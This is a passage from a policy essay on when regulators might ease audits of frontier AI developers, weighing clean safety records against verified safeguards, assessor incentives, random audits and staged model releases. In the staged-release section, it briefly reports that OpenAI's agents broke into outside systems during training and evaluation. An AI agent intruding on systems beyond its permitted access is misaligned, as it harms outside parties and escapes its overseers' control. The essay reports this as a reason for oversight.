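Audit frequency is harder to decide. Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor would choose how often to report on a developer based on the nature, severity and evolution of its risks, so a low-risk developer could get fewer reports than a high-risk one. The assessor would still have to report at least every six months, and the government could order an extra assessment at any time.

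### A clean record or verified safeguards

A regulator could instead base relief on an outside assessment of a developer's safeguards. If an assessor passes 90% of developers with adequate safeguards and 20% of those without, a pass is 4.5 times as likely for an adequate developer as for an inadequate one. By comparison, five clean years are only 1.05 times as likely at an annual catastrophe rate of 0.1% as at one of 1%. An assessor can also estimate r directly. For example, if tests show that a developer's automated monitoring catches everything a manual review would, dropping the manual review adds little risk.

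These pass rates are invented, and real assessors may do much worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation described the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods and assessors it would rely on. If a legislature enacted preemption first, it could lighten developers' duties before anyone knew how to check their safeguards.

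Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a similar question for a hypothetical treaty under which countries would cap the computing power developers may use to train a model, and would raise the cap when some condition was met. He calls an absence of AI incidents "weak evidence" for raising it, mainly because safety under the current cap may not continue under a higher one. He rates this condition medium for accuracy and high for verifiability. He rates progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's resilience to AI, high for accuracy and medium for verifiability.

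The high rating for verifiability seems generous, since OpenAI took months to find many of its own incidents. Finke also warns that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents deliberately. A developer could also provoke a competitor's model into misbehaving to end the competitor's relief.

None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed specifies criteria for ending the treaty entirely. He recommends a five-year limit. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, and the signatories would try to agree on them. He also urges AI companies, which already have necessary conditions for releasing a model, to develop these into sufficient ones. A clean record might be a reasonable necessary condition for relief, but it is far from sufficient.

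### California's SB 813

California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, lets the state designate independent verification organizations to assess the risks of AI systems. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating these organizations and procedures for suspending them. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary for developers. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

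The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the legal benefit of an assessment shrank as the bill progressed. An early version made certification an affirmative defence, so a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified at the time. A later version offered only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Every version tied the benefit to an assessment rather than to a clean safety record.

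The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a June version of the bill that would have created a seven-member commission to set minimum standards, as well as "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceeded them. The advanced standards would have been a natural basis for relief, because they would have identified developers that did more than the law required. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for so many industries, and the final law has neither the commission nor the two levels of standards.

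A newer proposal would give developers less choice. The Assure Act, a California bill, would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026).

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

An assessor that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient. Suppose competition leads the assessor in the earlier example to pass 95% of adequate developers and 80% of inadequate ones. An adequate developer is then only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as an inadequate one, so a pass provides little more evidence than the clean record did.

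Weil compares this conflict of interest to that of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities could shop for a favourable rating. SB 813 forbids assessors to accept payment that depends on the result, but a strict assessor could still lose repeat business. Governments could revoke the licences of lenient assessors, but Weil points out that this would require expertise they lack, which was the reason for using private assessors.

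Even a non-profit evaluator can depend on the company it investigates. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Neither fact shows that METR was lenient, but an evaluator that needs this much help would find its work harder if it lost a developer's cooperation.

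*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers pay assessors through a fund run by the regulator. No assessor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and assessors would rotate. Once the market for assessors matured, the government would assign a second assessor for each type of risk, and a marked difference between the two assessments would prompt a review. Anthropic has also called for government or pooled funding of evaluators.

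Weil would replace these assessors with insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk. He accepts that this works only for losses an insurer could pay, and wants public oversight to continue for the rest. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The government could revoke a negligent assessor's licence, but the assessor would not have to compensate the victims. ARI acknowledges that limited protection might attract more assessors to a new market, but would reduce that protection once the government relied mainly on their work.

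### Terms for granting relief

If a regulator with good assessors decides to audit a well-run developer less often, it should let the developer keep that relief after promptly and truthfully reporting a problem. ARI likewise proposes that regulators never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. The regulator could still require the developer to fix the cause of the problem, and could end the relief if the developer did not.

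Some audits should come at random. A developer on a fixed three-year schedule knows when the next audit is due, and at the recent pace it could release about 22 frontier models between audits. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A one-in-three chance of a surprise audit each year would require the same number of audits on average, but the developer could never be sure it was safe to cut corners. If inspectors also checked a random sample of the developer's logs, they could estimate how many incidents it had failed to report, including obscure ones.

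Relief should expire when a model reaches a new level of capability, because the old evidence may no longer apply. If it expired at every release, a developer would have to reapply about every seven weeks, which could cost more than the relief saved. Weil suggests more practical triggers for insurers to reassess a developer: a new frontier training run, a decision to release model weights, or capabilities beyond those already evaluated, but not ordinary updates. The FRONTIER Act would similarly give an assessor seven days to report that a new capability had invalidated an earlier finding.

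A developer may need to test a new model further even if it is probably safer than the old one. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a self-driving car has gone 69 million miles without a fatality and the assessor is 80% confident that the next version is safer, but that version still needs significantly more testing.

The regulator also needs to be able to withdraw relief quickly. Suppose a developer has become careless, and relief now adds a one-in-2,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $500 million a year. Withdrawing relief after a month would limit that harm to about $42 million, while waiting six years, as OSHA's rules once allowed for sites with high injury rates, would raise it to $3 billion. Relief should therefore end automatically after a failed audit or a concealed incident, and the developer should have to reapply.

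### Releasing a model in stages

A new model has no record of its own. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the resulting dilemma for self-driving cars. Only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about their safety, but that uncertainty is a reason not to allow it. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports Bishop and colleagues' argument that companies will have to build confidence during deployment, because early safety claims have a real chance of being wrong.

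Salako and Muhammad's method for staged deployment, which they call "confidence bootstrapping", sets a cautious limit on the risk over a finite future period and tightens that limit as the record of safe operation grows.

The earlier calculation for possibly fault-free software shows how this could work. Let P again be the prior probability of no dangerous fault, and let x be the chance that a faulty model would have got through its use so far without a failure. If the next stage involves k times as much use as all earlier stages combined, the chance of a failure in that stage is

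(1 − P)x(1 − xᵏ) / [P + (1 − P)x].

As before, the assessor uses the worst case, here the x that gives the highest risk.

| Use in the next stage, compared with all use so far | Worst-case risk if P is 90% | Worst-case risk if P is 98% |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| Half | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Equal | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Ten times | 7.3% | 1.4% |

With a prior of 90%, a tenfold jump in use has a worst-case risk of 7.3%, not much lower than the 10% risk with no record. The first stage has no earlier use to draw on, so it has to take place where a failure would do little harm. After that, a developer that expands total use by one-tenth at each stage would need about 24 stages to increase it tenfold.

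The calculation assumes that later use resembles earlier use. A few trusted customers are unlikely to try to build a biological weapon, so their clean record would show little about the risk of releasing the model to everyone. The stages also have to include use inside the company, since OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during training and evaluation.

### Refusing relief altogether

Some proposals leave little or no room for relief. Under ARI's blueprint, no examination result would give a developer immunity or a presumption against liability. Technical standards could loosen as safety science advanced, but only if the public kept at least the same margin of safety. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for a mandatory, independent evaluation of every frontier model before release and continued oversight afterwards. A developer with $20 billion in revenue can easily afford such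 requirements, since a duty costing $50 million a year takes only 0.25% of that revenue.

But refusing relief can waste inspectors' time. ARI itself expects that the government could maintain enough expertise, but probably not enough capacity, to examine every developer continuously. Suppose an audit cuts a developer's catastrophe risk by one-tenth, and the regulator cannot carry out more audits. Moving an audit from a developer with a risk of 0.95% a year to one with a risk of 1.9% adds 0.095 percentage points of risk at the safer developer and removes 0.19 at the other. Total risk falls, even though the increase at the safer developer is 19 times the one-in-20,000 increase that would cancel a $50 million saving.

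This argument doesn't require accurate estimates of either risk, as long as the regulator can tell which developer is more dangerous and an audit helps both about equally. But if six developers have all avoided a catastrophe, the regulator can't rank them by that record and has to inspect their safeguards or compare their precursor incidents. Hiring more inspectors may also be better than granting relief. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, auditing even the safer developer prevents $950 million of expected harm a year, which would justify hiring many inspectors.

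Refusing relief could also entrench the largest companies. A duty that costs $50 million to meet would take 10% of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million, but a smaller share of a larger company's revenue. Relief for a long clean record would add to this advantage, because a new company has no record. Exempting smaller developers addresses the problem more directly. The FRONTIER Act applies its heaviest duties only to companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Relief for verified safeguards is also fairer to a new company than relief for a clean record, because the company could qualify as soon as an assessor had checked its safeguards.
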